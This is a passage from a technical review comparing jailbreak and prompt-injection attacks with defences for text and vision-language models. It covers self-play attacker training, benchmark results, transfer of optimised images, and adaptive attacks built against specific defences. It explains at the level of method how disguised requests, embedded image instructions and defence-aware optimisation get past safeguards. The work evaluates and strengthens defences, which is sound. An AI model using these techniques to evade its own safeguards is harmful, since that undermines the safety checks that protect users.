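Self-RedTeam did better on three of the four tests and no better on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people have shared online. The largest gain was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of self-play. The training set contained plain requests. In runs with an attacker, the attacker rewrote some of them, but the defender trained alone seems to have practised on undisguised requests. Some of the gain could therefore come from seeing disguised requests at all, rather than from facing an attacker that was still learning. Testing a defender trained on a large fixed set of rewritten requests would separate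 the two effects.

Attacks that search for weaknesses in the finished model still worked fairly often. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play reduced the ASR from 21.8% to 10.8% for PAIR, in which another model keeps refining a prompt, and from 17.0% to 10.5% for AutoDAN. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76% before training. Self-RedTeam did not increase over-refusal on XSTest, where the model answered 96.3% of the harmless questions, up from 95.6%.

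### GPT-Red: one attacker against many defenders

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version of self-play at OpenAI. The researchers train a separate attacker against a varied group of defenders. Before submitting an attack, the attacker can test drafts on the defender, read its responses and revise the drafts, much as a human tester would. The defender earns reward for ignoring the injected instruction and completing its original task.

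In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to learn the weaknesses of each. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed models and found that attacks that worked on one model often failed on the other eight.

Wallace and colleagues also tested which kind of attacker produces the most robust defender. In smaller controlled runs, they trained defenders against three attackers:

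- a frozen model that writes attacks from instructions alone
- a frozen model that can also query the defender and revise its attacks
- an attacker that learns through self-play

The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and finished with the highest average robustness on held-out tests. These tests covered only direct prompt injection, in which a user writes a message to override the developer's instructions. The comparison shows that training the attacker helps, but without an attacker that was trained beforehand and then frozen, it can't show how much of the benefit comes from training both sides together. Wallace and colleagues say that attackers trained alone did worse against unfamiliar defenders and repeated themselves more, but they don't show those results.

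OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's robustness to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may not explain the whole improvement. In a separate set of held-out scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time, even though it could query GPT-5.6 while preparing its attacks. That is a demanding test, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and a different attacker might find other weaknesses.

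GPT-Red also trained on images. In some tasks, it used an image generator to place instructions in a web advertisement or a scanned document that the defender had to read. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it has had less training on images and on jailbreaks than on other tasks, so its results provide little evidence about image jailbreaks.

### Alternating updates with GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each output against others for the same input. Where PPO needs a second component to predict the expected score, GRPO samples a group of outputs and computes

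$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four attacks on the same goal earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the advantages are about 0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. A weak attacker facing a strong defender can therefore stop improving.

AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), first trains the attacker on its own, then switches between updating the attacker and updating the defender every ten steps. The attacker's reward rises as the reply comes closer to fulfilling the harmful goal, and the defender's reward is one minus the attacker's. On harmless requests, the defender is rewarded for being helpful.

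The table compares defenders built on the text model Qwen2.5-7B. AdvGame is an earlier co-training method that learns from preferences between pairs of answers. The first four result columns show the ASR in per cent, and the last shows the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that the model did not refuse.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
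| Original model | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 |

AdvGame was the safest overall but refused many more harmless questions than AdvGRPO. Training against the larger attacker made the AdvGRPO defender more robust, but the defender then answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which are written to look harmful (88.8%, compared with 95.6% after training against the smaller attacker).

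Bullwinkel and colleagues took the figures for the first three defenders from the AdvGame paper. Liu and colleagues report much better results for Self-RedTeam on the same base model, with an ASR of 22.2% on DAN and 96.0% of harmless XSTest questions answered. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking Self-RedTeam.

Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the training three times with different random seeds. Without the attacker's initial training, the average ASR on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 16.9 points. The initial training probably helps, though three runs are too few to estimate how much.

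AdvGRPO's attacks became less varied during training, even though the defender kept changing. Two techniques for encouraging variety did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the lack of variety may explain the defender's weakness on DAN, whose prompts differ in style from the attacker's. Given this result and GPT-Red's trouble with a single defender, Self-RedTeam's varied attacks seem less likely to be an automatic result of joint training.

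### SecTOW: joint training with images in the input

In *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply joint training to a VLM. Both the attacker and the defender start as Qwen2-VL-7B. The attacker sees an image and, without changing it, either writes a harmful question to go with it or makes an existing harmful question harder to recognise.

In each of three rounds, the attacker trains with GRPO against the current defender. It then writes new questions, and Dai and colleagues keep those that succeed in at least half of repeated attempts. The defender trains on these together with an equal number of ordinary examples. Its reward is 1 when it correctly refuses or answers and 0 otherwise. Training stops early if the attacker's questions become too repetitive or the defender refuses 5% of harmless inputs in a validation set.

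Dai and colleagues compared SecTOW with ordinary fine-tuning on VLGuard's examples. They stopped training one fine-tuned version early to avoid over-refusal, and used it as SecTOW's starting point. The first three rows show the ASR, and the last shows the refusal rate on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, stopped early | SecTOW, round 1 | SecTOW, round 3 |
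|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV-28K | 19.2 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| FigStep | 33.2 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 67.3 | 14.0 | 42.8 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Refusals on MMMU | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

SecTOW combined low attack success rates with few refusals, which neither fine-tuned model managed. But most of the improvement came in the first round, before the attacker had faced a defender trained on its questions. That round also introduced reinforcement learning and new data, and Dai and colleagues don't report results for reinforcement learning on the original VLGuard examples alone. The later rounds helped, but the table doesn't show that repeated competition caused most of the gains.

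Varied attacks made the defender more robust. Without the check on repetitive questions, the final ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 37.4% instead of 3.0%. The attacker still earned high rewards, but the defender learned little from its questions.

The main experiments include neither optimised images such as ImgJP nor a new attacker trained against the final defender. Dai and colleagues tested their attackers on the original Qwen2-VL-7B, where the ASR rose from 33.9% after one round to 55.1% after three. The attacker improved, but these tests don't measure how well the final defender would resist it. MMMU is also an easy test of over-refusal because few exam questions sound dangerous.

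### VLMGuard-R1: a rewriter that sees the image

*VLMGuard-R1* (Chen, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning, though its name may suggest reinforcement learning, and trains no attacker. Its defence rewrites the user's text before it reaches the VLM, as BlueSuffix does. Unlike BlueSuffix's rewriter, this one also reads the image, so it can catch requests that become dangerous only when text and image are combined. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes about wanting to embrace a new world and attaches an image looking down from a rooftop.

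To make the training data, Chen and colleagues gave a large VLM requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. For each request, the VLM compared the answers, looked for the source of the risk in the text, the image and their combination, and wrote a safer version of the request. They then trained Qwen2-VL-7B on about 10,000 examples to produce such rewrites directly.

They had GPT-4o score safety from 0 to 10 instead of measuring an ASR. On SIUO, which pairs text and images that are harmless separately but unsafe together, the average score over five VLMs rose from 4.6 to 6.5. The headline 43.59% increase is the average of the five relative gains. Helpfulness rose for two models and fell for three, most sharply for InternVL2.5-78B, from 63.0 to 50.6.

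The rewriter needed harmless training examples to preserve performance on ordinary questions. Without them, it reduced InternVL2.5-38B's score on ordinary VLGuard questions from 93 to 73, compared with a score of 94 when they were included. All the safety tests used existing benchmarks, so they do not show how well the rewriter works when an attacker optimises against it.

### What carries over to images

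The theorem applies to an attacker that can choose any image as well as to one that can choose any prompt. But SecTOW's attacker cannot change pixels, so even a perfect equilibrium in its game would not guarantee that the defender can resist optimised noise.

Widening the attacker's options is harder for images than for text. A language model can explore different requests by sampling different words, and it can learn from a single reward per attempt. An image has many pixel values, which can vary almost continuously, so a single reward gives very little information about which ones to change. ImgJP avoids this problem by using the defender's gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each pixel value.

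An attacker can also use an image generator, as GPT-Red does. This suits attacks with visible content, such as FigStep's pictures of words, but an ordinary image generator is unlikely to produce the precise noise that ImgJP finds. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes self-play with an attacker that creates altered images, so such an attacker can be trained. That attacker is meant to cause mistakes in perception, however, and it first needs fine-tuning on examples of successful alterations.

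SafeMLLM's gradient-based attack step is therefore a better starting point for generating optimised noise than a trained language model. A defender could train against both, with gradients producing the image perturbation and a learning attacker producing the text and visible content. None of the joint-training studies described here tests that combination.

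## Independent comparisons and transferred attacks

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks, run them and set up the rival defences themselves. If one paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% and another reports 1%, the second defence isn't necessarily better, because the papers may have used different attacks, questions or judges. The SafeMLLM and BlueSuffix papers offer a rare chance to see how much results can vary between papers, because both tested the same three older defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B with four of the same attacks.

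### The same tests, different scores

Each cell gives two ASR measurements in per cent, the first from the SafeMLLM paper (Yin and colleagues) and the second from the BlueSuffix paper (Zhao and colleagues).

| Attack | No defence | VLGuard | R2D2 | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 75 / 75 | 88 / 57 | 61 / 63 | 9 / 17 |
| GCG | 62 / 60 | 79 / 58 | 32 / 35 | 3 / 7 |
| AutoDAN | 89 / 80 | 81 / 71 | 25 / 26 | 27 / 30 |
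| VAA | 42.5 / 57.5 | 10 / 10 | 12.5 / 17.5 | 2.5 / 5 |

The two papers report the same ImgJP success rate against the undefended model, but VLGuard raises that rate in the first paper and lowers it in the second. CAT protects the model well in both, although ImgJP succeeds against CAT almost twice as often in the second.

With 100 questions per test, chance could explain the gap between 9% and 17%. Yin and colleagues took the first 100 questions from AdvBench, while Zhao and colleagues drew 100 at random. If that were the only difference between the papers, chance could not explain the gap between 57% and 88%. But ImgJP uses one image for all the questions, so an unusually good or bad image would shift the whole score.

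The judges also differed. Yin and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to pass any answer that promises to help but contains nothing of substance. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o an example in which a response that starts by announcing a harmful plan counts as harmful. Zhao and colleagues' judge may therefore mark more answers as harmful, which would fit CAT's higher score but not VLGuard's lower one.

The attacks may also have differed. Yin and colleagues optimised a new image against each defended model. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they did the same or reused the image they had made for undefended LLaVA. A reused image would probably do worse against VLGuard, as their results show. But it should also do worse against R2D2 and CAT, and the R2D2 scores differ by at most 5 points on any attack.

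The 7B version of MiniGPT-4 that Yin and colleagues tested uses Llama 2 as its language model, whereas Zhao and colleagues used a version built on Vicuna. This difference doesn't affect the LLaVA results, but it is another reason not to merge the two papers' tables.

None of these explanations fits the whole pattern on its own, and the papers don't give enough detail to choose among them. Their results for one defence differ by 31 points, so SafeMLLM's 6% and BlueSuffix's 0% for ImgJP on this model don't show which of the two is stronger.

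### MMJ-Bench: four defences under the same conditions

Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed many of these differences in *MMJ-Bench* by running six attacks and four defences on six open VLMs, with the same 200 harmful requests and the same judges. The paper appeared at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2025.

Of the four defenses, only VLGuard changes the model's weights. AdaShield adds a warning to the prompt, and in the version shown below, a language model helped refine that warning. JailGuard rotates the image by random angles and checks whether the model's answers disagree. CIDER removes noise from the image with a diffusion model and measures how much less closely the image then matches the request. A large drop suggests that the noise carried harmful content. When JailGuard or CIDER detects an attack, the system refuses.

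The table shows the average ASR in per cent on the four models for which Weng and colleagues report every defence: two versions of LLaVA, Qwen-VL and the smaller MiniGPT-4. They tested AdaShield only against images with visible harmful content and CIDER only against optimised noise, the attacks each was designed to stop. The VAA row is for the smallest of three noise limits.

| Attack | No defence | VLGuard | AdaShield | CIDER | JailGuard |
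|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 31.3 | 8.5 | 0.6 | – | 17.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 25.3 | 7.5 | 1.7 | – | 15.3 |
| HADES | 27.0 | 2.9 | 1.2 | – | 16.4 |
| VAA | 33.1 | 2.6 | – | 3.9 | 23.1 |
| ImgJP | 37.4 | 2.3 | – | 2.8 | 22.4 |

AdaShield did best against visible content, while VLGuard and CIDER performed almost equally well against noise. Only VLGuard did well against both. Weng and colleagues rank VLGuard first on HADES too, but they compare its average over four models with AdaShield's over six. On the same four models, AdaShield let fewer attacks through.

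VLGuard's results also differ widely between models, which its average doesn't show. On both versions of LLaVA, no attack succeeded. On Qwen-VL, FigStep's ASR fell only from 42% to 33%, and MM-SafetyBench's from 27% to 25%.

The cost to ordinary answers varied at least as much. These are the MM-Vet scores, out of 100:

| Model | No defence | VLGuard | AdaShield | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
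| LLaVA-1.5 | 30.6 | 30.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 28.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 26.2 | 29.8 |
| Qwen-VL | 49.2 | 50.4 | 49.5 | 29.2 | 24.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, 7B | 22.7 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |

Both detectors lowered every score, probably because they mistook ordinary images for attacks. Weng and colleagues describe AdaShield's effect as minimal to positive, which is true of most models, but it halved LLaVA-1.5's score. Jiang and colleagues also found that AdaShield made ordinary answers worse.

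VLGuard has the best balance of safety and usefulness in these tests, but that may depend heavily on how the model is trained. Weng and colleagues mixed 5,000 ordinary examples into the training data to preserve usefulness. In the SecTOW experiments, Qwen2-VL fine-tuned on VLGuard's examples refused a fifth of harmless exam questions.

### What two judges made of the same answers

Weng and colleagues scored the undefended models' answers twice, once with GPT-4 and once with a classifier from HarmBench, the source of the harmful requests. For FigStep on LLaVA-1.5, the ASR was 84% when scored by GPT-4 and 50.5% when scored by the classifier. For ImgJP on the same model, the two results were much closer, at 61.5% and 57%.

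They attribute this to VLMs often describing a picture of harmful words without doing what the words ask. GPT-4 counted such descriptions as harmful, while the classifier may not have. GPT-4's instructions make this more likely, because they include the model's answer but not the request. HADES was the strongest attack on average by GPT-4's scores, while ImgJP was the strongest of the named attacks by the classifier's.

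Scoring the same answers with a different judge can shift the score by more than 30 points. The choice of judge had a much smaller effect on scores for ImgJP, the attack on which the SafeMLLM and BlueSuffix papers disagree, though those papers used other judges.

A low ASR can also mean that the model failed to understand the attack. InstructBLIP often repeated the words in FigStep's pictures. MiniGPT-4 misread the request as an instruction to produce an image and replied that it was a text-based model. FigStep's ASR on the 7B version of MiniGPT-4 was only 6% according to the classifier, but improving that model's reading could raise the figure without weakening its safety training.

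### OmniSafeBench-MM: more attacks and a stricter definition of success

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) built a larger collection, *OmniSafeBench-MM*, with 13 attacks, 15 defences and harmful requests in 50 categories. They tested ten open and eight commercial models, but did not run every attack or defence on every model.

They score each answer for harmfulness $H$ from 1 to 10, for how well it does what the user asked, $A$, from 1 to 5, and for detail $D$ from 1 to 5. An attack succeeds only if

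$$H \ge 3, \quad A \ge 3 \quad \text{and} \quad D \ge 3$$

An answer that scores 7 for harmfulness, 4 for following the request and 2 for detail counts as borderline and is excluded from the ASR, though many judges would call it harmful. Excluding such answers makes the ASRs much lower than in other papers. ImgJP's ASR on the 13B version of MiniGPT-4 is 15.4% here, compared with 65% in the SafeMLLM paper, although the questions also differ.

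Jia and colleagues tested 13 defences on GPT-4o, all of which filter or change the model's input or output. They used four attacks that need no access to the model's parameters: FigStep; CS-DJ, which surrounds the harmful content with distracting pictures; MML, which disguises the request and has the model decode it; and HIMRD, which splits the request between the image and the text. The table shows the ASR in per cent for seven of the defences and the simple average over the four attacks.

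| Defence on GPT-4o | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 9.7 | 56.6 | 12.9 | 25.5 |
| QGuard | 18.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| MLLM-Protector | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| AdaShield, fixed warning | 9.1 | 1.3 | 37.9 | 1.4 | 12.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 13.6 |
| CIDER | 3.2 | 9.2 | 55.5 | 10.1 | 19.5 |
| JailGuard | 3.1 | 9.1 | 56.1 | 10.1 | 19.6 |
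| LlavaGuard | 21.4 | 9.2 | 56.3 | 12.1 | 24.8 |

QGuard, which screens requests, and MLLM-Protector, which checks answers and rewrites harmful ones, have the lowest averages of the 13 defences because they almost completely stopped MML, by far the most successful attack. The ranking depends on which attacks a benchmark includes. Without MML, AdaShield would come first with an average of 3.9%, and QGuard's would be 7.5%. JailGuard, the weakest defence in MMJ-Bench, was the best of all against CS-DJ and nearly useless against MML.

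Jia and colleagues describe another output filter, ShieldLM, as consistently effective. By their own figures, it reduced MML's ASR only from 56.6% to 56.3%.

They report no scores on harmless tasks with the defences in place, so QGuard's result on MML is hard to interpret. The filter may have detected the hidden requests, or it may block anything in such an odd format. Testing it on harmless requests disguised in the same way would show which explanation is right.

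Two further defences, VLGuard and CoCA, change the model or how it generates text, so Jia and colleagues tested them on LLaVA-1.5. VLGuard lowered HIMRD's ASR from 20.2% to 1.2%, and CoCA lowered it to 0.3%. Both reduced FigStep's ASR to zero or close to it. CoCA's developers reported a much weaker result, with FigStep still succeeding 42.7% of the time. But FigStep's ASR without a defence was 76% in their tests and only 15.5% in Jia and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the latter defined success more strictly. That definition requires detail, so CoCA would also score well if its amplified safety principle made answers vaguer without preventing them.

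CS-DJ never succeeded against undefended LLaVA-1.5, and MML succeeded less than 1% of the time. Both attacks succeeded much more often against GPT-4o, which suggests that LLaVA can't follow them, much as MiniGPT-4 couldn't follow FigStep. The paper also reports that VLGuard slightly increased MML's ASR on LLaVA, and suggests that safety training can create new weaknesses. The evidence for this is very weak, since MML's ASR was around 1% both with and without VLGuard.

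### Defences that the benchmarks leave out

Between them, the two benchmarks test only two defences of the kinds covered in the earlier sections, VLGuard and CoCA. Neither includes SafeMLLM, BlueSuffix, SafePTR, DTR or ASTRA. Weng and colleagues list textual unlearning among existing defences but did not test it. These comparisons therefore provide no support for the methods with the lowest self-reported attack success rates.

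The omission matters most for methods that change the model's weights or hidden states. A filter such as QGuard works with almost any VLM, so researchers can move it to a newer model fairly easily. They have to retrain SafeMLLM for each model, and they have to find the vulnerable layers before they can apply SafePTR. Applying a method to a new model also involves choices that its developers didn't make. VLGuard's three scores for ImgJP on LLaVA-1.5 are 88%, 57% and, in MMJ-Bench, 0%, which suggests that such choices might matter a lot.

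### How newer models do without added defences

Jia and colleagues also ran the four attacks on undefended models released in 2025. The ASR in per cent was:

| Model | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.0 | 15.8 | 50.7 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 23.4 | 13.9 | 52.2 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27B (open) | 21.6 | 28.3 | 54.7 | 44.3 |
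| GLM-4.1V, 9B (open) | 30.9 | 51.3 | 22.7 | 43.1 |

GPT-5's average is 8.6%, compared with 25.5% for GPT-4o. Only two of the 13 defences helped GPT-4o at least as much as switching to GPT-5 did. The gain may not come entirely from the model's training, because OpenAI may have added filters around GPT-5.

Newer models are not all safer, however. FigStep, an attack from 2023, still succeeded about half the time against GLM-4.1V. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best, but MML worked better on GPT-5 and CS-DJ on Claude Sonnet 4.

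FigStep and MML work on many models because they depend on abilities most VLMs share, such as reading text in a picture. By contrast, attackers tune optimised noise to one model's parameters.

### Does optimised noise work on other models?

An attack can transfer to a new model, to new requests, or to a system with a defence that was absent when the attack was developed. Success in one case doesn't imply success in the others. For example, ImgJP's image works on questions that weren't used to make it, but that shows only transfer to new requests on the same model.

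In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) optimised images against single VLMs and groups of VLMs, using more than 40 open models. The images reliably jailbroke the models they were optimised against but had little or no effect on others, even when two models shared an image encoder or a language model. They transferred partially between near copies, such as two checkpoints from the same training run. Transfer to a particular model also improved when the researchers optimised an image against a larger group of models very similar to it. Text attacks such as GCG had seemed to transfer much more easily.

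MMJ-Bench appears to contradict this. Weng and colleagues made their ImgJP image on three MiniGPT models, and it succeeded 57% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. But they also sent the same requests with a blank image. The table gives the ASR in per cent, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, on models that weren't used to make the images. The VAA row averages results over three noise limits, and all its images were made on MiniGPT-4.

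| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen-VL | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 29.0 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 17.5 |
| Blank image | 59.0 | 31.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| ImgJP, transferred | 57.0 | 30.5 | 11.0 | 43.0 |
| VAA, transferred | 52.7 | 33.5 | 11.7 | 43.7 |

On LLaVA-1.5, a blank image did as well as the optimised ones. Almost all of the apparent transfer came from adding any image to the request. The optimised noise added almost nothing on LLaVA-1.6 and only a few points on Qwen-VL, which broadly agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings. The blank-image results are easy to miss because the table of attacks in the AAAI version of *MMJ-Bench* omits them.

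InstructBLIP is a real exception, with an ASR about four times as high as with a blank image. It shares much with MiniGPT-4, including the same type of image encoder and, in some versions, the Q-Former and a Vicuna language model. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues found that shared parts were not enough for transfer. In the reverse direction, VAA images made on InstructBLIP did worse than a blank image on both sizes of MiniGPT-4. BAP images made on LLaVA may be another exception, since they often worked on Gemini in BlueSuffix's tests before DiffPure cleaned them.

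The blank image doubled the rate of harmful answers in LLaVA-1.5, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it usually led to more refusals in commercial models. An experimenter who compares an adversarial image only with a text prompt can easily attribute to the noise an effect that any picture would have had.

VLGuard's ASR of 0% for ImgJP on LLaVA-1.5 in MMJ-Bench therefore shows that the model learned to refuse harmful requests that come with an uninformative picture. This is an improvement, because the undefended model answered more than half of them. But it doesn't show that VLGuard can withstand effective adversarial noise, and Yin and colleagues' result of 88%, with an image optimised against the defended model, suggests that it can't. CIDER looks for adversarial noise, so it might not react to a blank image, even though a blank image worked as well as the noise against LLaVA-1.5.

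### Attacks designed to carry over

Two attacks from 2026 reportedly transfer much better. One of them, UltraBreak, still optimises an image using one model's gradients, but it tries to keep the image from depending too closely on that model. It varies the image as it optimises and favours simpler patterns, since fine-grained noise tends to exploit quirks of a single model. It also rewards answers that are close in meaning to the target instead of requiring exact words. ImgJP has a narrower target, a fixed affirmative opening, and an image tuned to make one model produce that opening may have no effect on another. The UltraBreak paper reports that its images work on both new models and new requests.

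Schaeffer and colleagues' result therefore seems to apply to the optimisation methods they tried, rather than to image attacks in general. Older attacks such as ImgJP and VAA may still fail to transfer, so blocking their transferred images does not show that a defence can stop the newer attacks.

The Multi-Faceted Attack (AAAI 2026) combines text, an image and methods that target the filters companies place around their models. The text hides the harmful request inside a larger task with competing aims, so that helping with the task conflicts with refusing. The image is optimised against an image encoder, and many VLMs may use the same encoder or a similar one. The attack succeeded 58.5% of the time overall and 52.8% on commercial models.

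The Multi-Faceted Attack tests transfer to new models and new defences at once, which is closer to what a deployed system faces than an image sent to an unprotected model. This breadth also makes its headline figures hard to compare with the earlier failures. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether an image alone could make an unfamiliar model comply, whereas this attack also relies on text, and disguised requests in plain language often transfer between models without any image. The 52.8% success rate is for the whole combination, so it is an upper limit on what the optimised image adds.

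## Attacks designed against the defence

Most of the low attack success rates (ASRs) in the earlier sections were measured using attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. Many defences are public, so an attacker can run a copy, see what it blocks and change the attack until something gets through. An adaptive test measures how well a defence works against such an attacker.

The difference lies in what the attacker optimises. A transferred attack looks for a change $\mathcal{A}$ to the image and text that maximises $\log p(y^* \mid \mathcal{A}(x_v, x_t))$, the log-probability of the harmful answer, and the defence $\mathcal{D}$ comes in only afterwards. In an adaptive attack, the attacker solves

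$$\max_{\mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y^* \mid \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{A}(x_v, x_t)))\big]$$

The average is needed because some defences make random choices, such as which noise to add to an image, and the attack has to work whatever those choices are. If the defence changes the model instead of the input, $p$ is the changed model's probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one altered image makes the harmful answer 90% likely on the bare model but only 2% likely once a filter has smoothed the image. A second image makes the harmful answer 50% likely on the bare model and 40% likely after smoothing. A transferred attack would use the first image because it works best on the bare model, and the filter would look almost perfect. An adaptive attack takes the filter into account, so it would find the second image and still get the harmful answer 40% of the time.

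### What an adaptive test requires

Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works, a principle dating back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. One of their examples is MELON, a defence for text-based agents that runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. An automated attack that used no information about MELON beat it 76% of the time. When the attack used full knowledge of how MELON works, it succeeded 95% of the time.

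The attacker also has to optimise against the whole defence at once. If a system cleans the image, rewrites the text and then screens the answer, an attack that survives the cleaning may still fail at the screening. When gradients cannot pass through a component, as with a commercial model that rewrites the text, the attacker can use methods that need only the system's final answers, such as reinforcement learning or trial and error.

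Sometimes the usual goal of an attack is exactly what the defence looks for, and the attacker has to change the goal. The developers of *VLMShield* (2026), a defence against malicious prompts, did this when they attacked their own system. Their image attack minimises

$$L_{\text{adaptive}} = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{evade}}$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is small when the attack works on the model, $L_{\text{evade}}$ is small when the attack gets past the defence, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. With $\lambda = 0$, this is an ordinary attack that ignores the defence. With $\lambda = 1$, the attack only tries to evade, which is close to what Jiang and colleagues tried against DTR. A thorough test would try several values in between.

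Finally, the search needs enough computing time. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not secure if an attacker with a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Some developers treat the computation an attack requires as a strength of their defence. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025), which proposes an image cleaner related to DiffPure, cites the "prohibitively high time complexity" of adaptive attacks as a reason for its robustness. Its adaptive tests measured captions and answers to questions about images, not jailbreaks. Heavy computation does deter casual attackers, but it offers less protection against an image that works for many requests, because someone has to make that image only once.

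### The Purple Problem

A defence can fail because its developers define harm poorly or because they cannot enforce a good definition. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) separated the two causes by using a definition nobody could dispute, in which an answer is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". They trained three text models never to write the word, using questions likely to elicit it, such as what colour red and blue make.

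The training worked perfectly on ordinary questions, but GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to the prompt, made the trained models write "purple" almost every time. Kim and colleagues then trained the models further on ten of these strings, as many developers would. They also tried a different defence, in which ChatGPT paraphrased each question before the model read it.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the word.

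| Model | Trained on GCG strings: older strings | Trained on GCG strings: new search | Paraphrasing: ordinary GCG | Paraphrasing: attack built for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100 | 8.7 | 100 | 10.2 |
| Vicuna | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 37.5 |
| Llama-2-chat | 100 | 7.7 | 99.6 | 17.9 |

Kim and colleagues optimised the "older strings" against the models as they were before the extra training. The strings were new to the models, but that column doesn't measure how well the finished models resist attacks designed against them. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search on the finished models, the protection almost vanished.

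On Llama-IT, the new search took more than four times as many steps as before. On Llama-2-chat, it succeeded only after Kim and colleagues changed how they ran it. A tester who kept GCG's usual settings could have wrongly concluded that both defences held.

The study's output filter did not have this problem. It blocks any finished answer that contains "purple", so no input can get around it. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend output filters as a baseline. The guarantee depends on a perfect definition of what to block, though, and real filters have to rely on a classifier to identify harm. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier to filter one model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, it rejected 64.3% of them.

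### BlueSuffix's test of itself

Unlike many developers of VLM defences, Zhao and colleagues tested their defence, BlueSuffix, against an adaptive attack. They assumed an attacker who knows every component, including the trained suffix writer. They ran BAP again on prompts that BlueSuffix had already cleaned and rewritten, then passed the results through BlueSuffix a second time before giving them to LLaVA. Averaged over the 13 topics of MM-SafetyBench, the ASR rose from 4.65% to 5.64%.

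That is a very small change. The topic percentages work out to a rise from about 75 to about 90 harmful answers out of 1,680, which could be due to chance. The ASR went up in seven topics, down in three and stayed the same in three. The largest rise was in legal advice, from 3.08% to 7.69%.

The test shows that an attacker cannot beat BlueSuffix just by starting from text and images it has already processed. This could have worked if the rewriter had left its own output unchanged the second time and let a new attack through.

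However, the test is a weak measure of what an informed attacker could do. The attacker supposedly knows everything about BlueSuffix but uses that knowledge only to choose a starting point. As Zhao and colleagues describe the procedure, BlueSuffix purifies the result only after BAP has finished, so the search appears to get no feedback about which changes survive. In the notation above, BAP still maximises the first expression, with a different $x_v$ and $x_t$, and DiffPure can remove the new noise just as it removed the old.

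BAP is also the attack that BlueSuffix should handle best, because Zhao and colleagues trained the suffix writer on BAP prompts. The test keeps BAP's usual goal and does not include a version that moves the harmful words into the picture.

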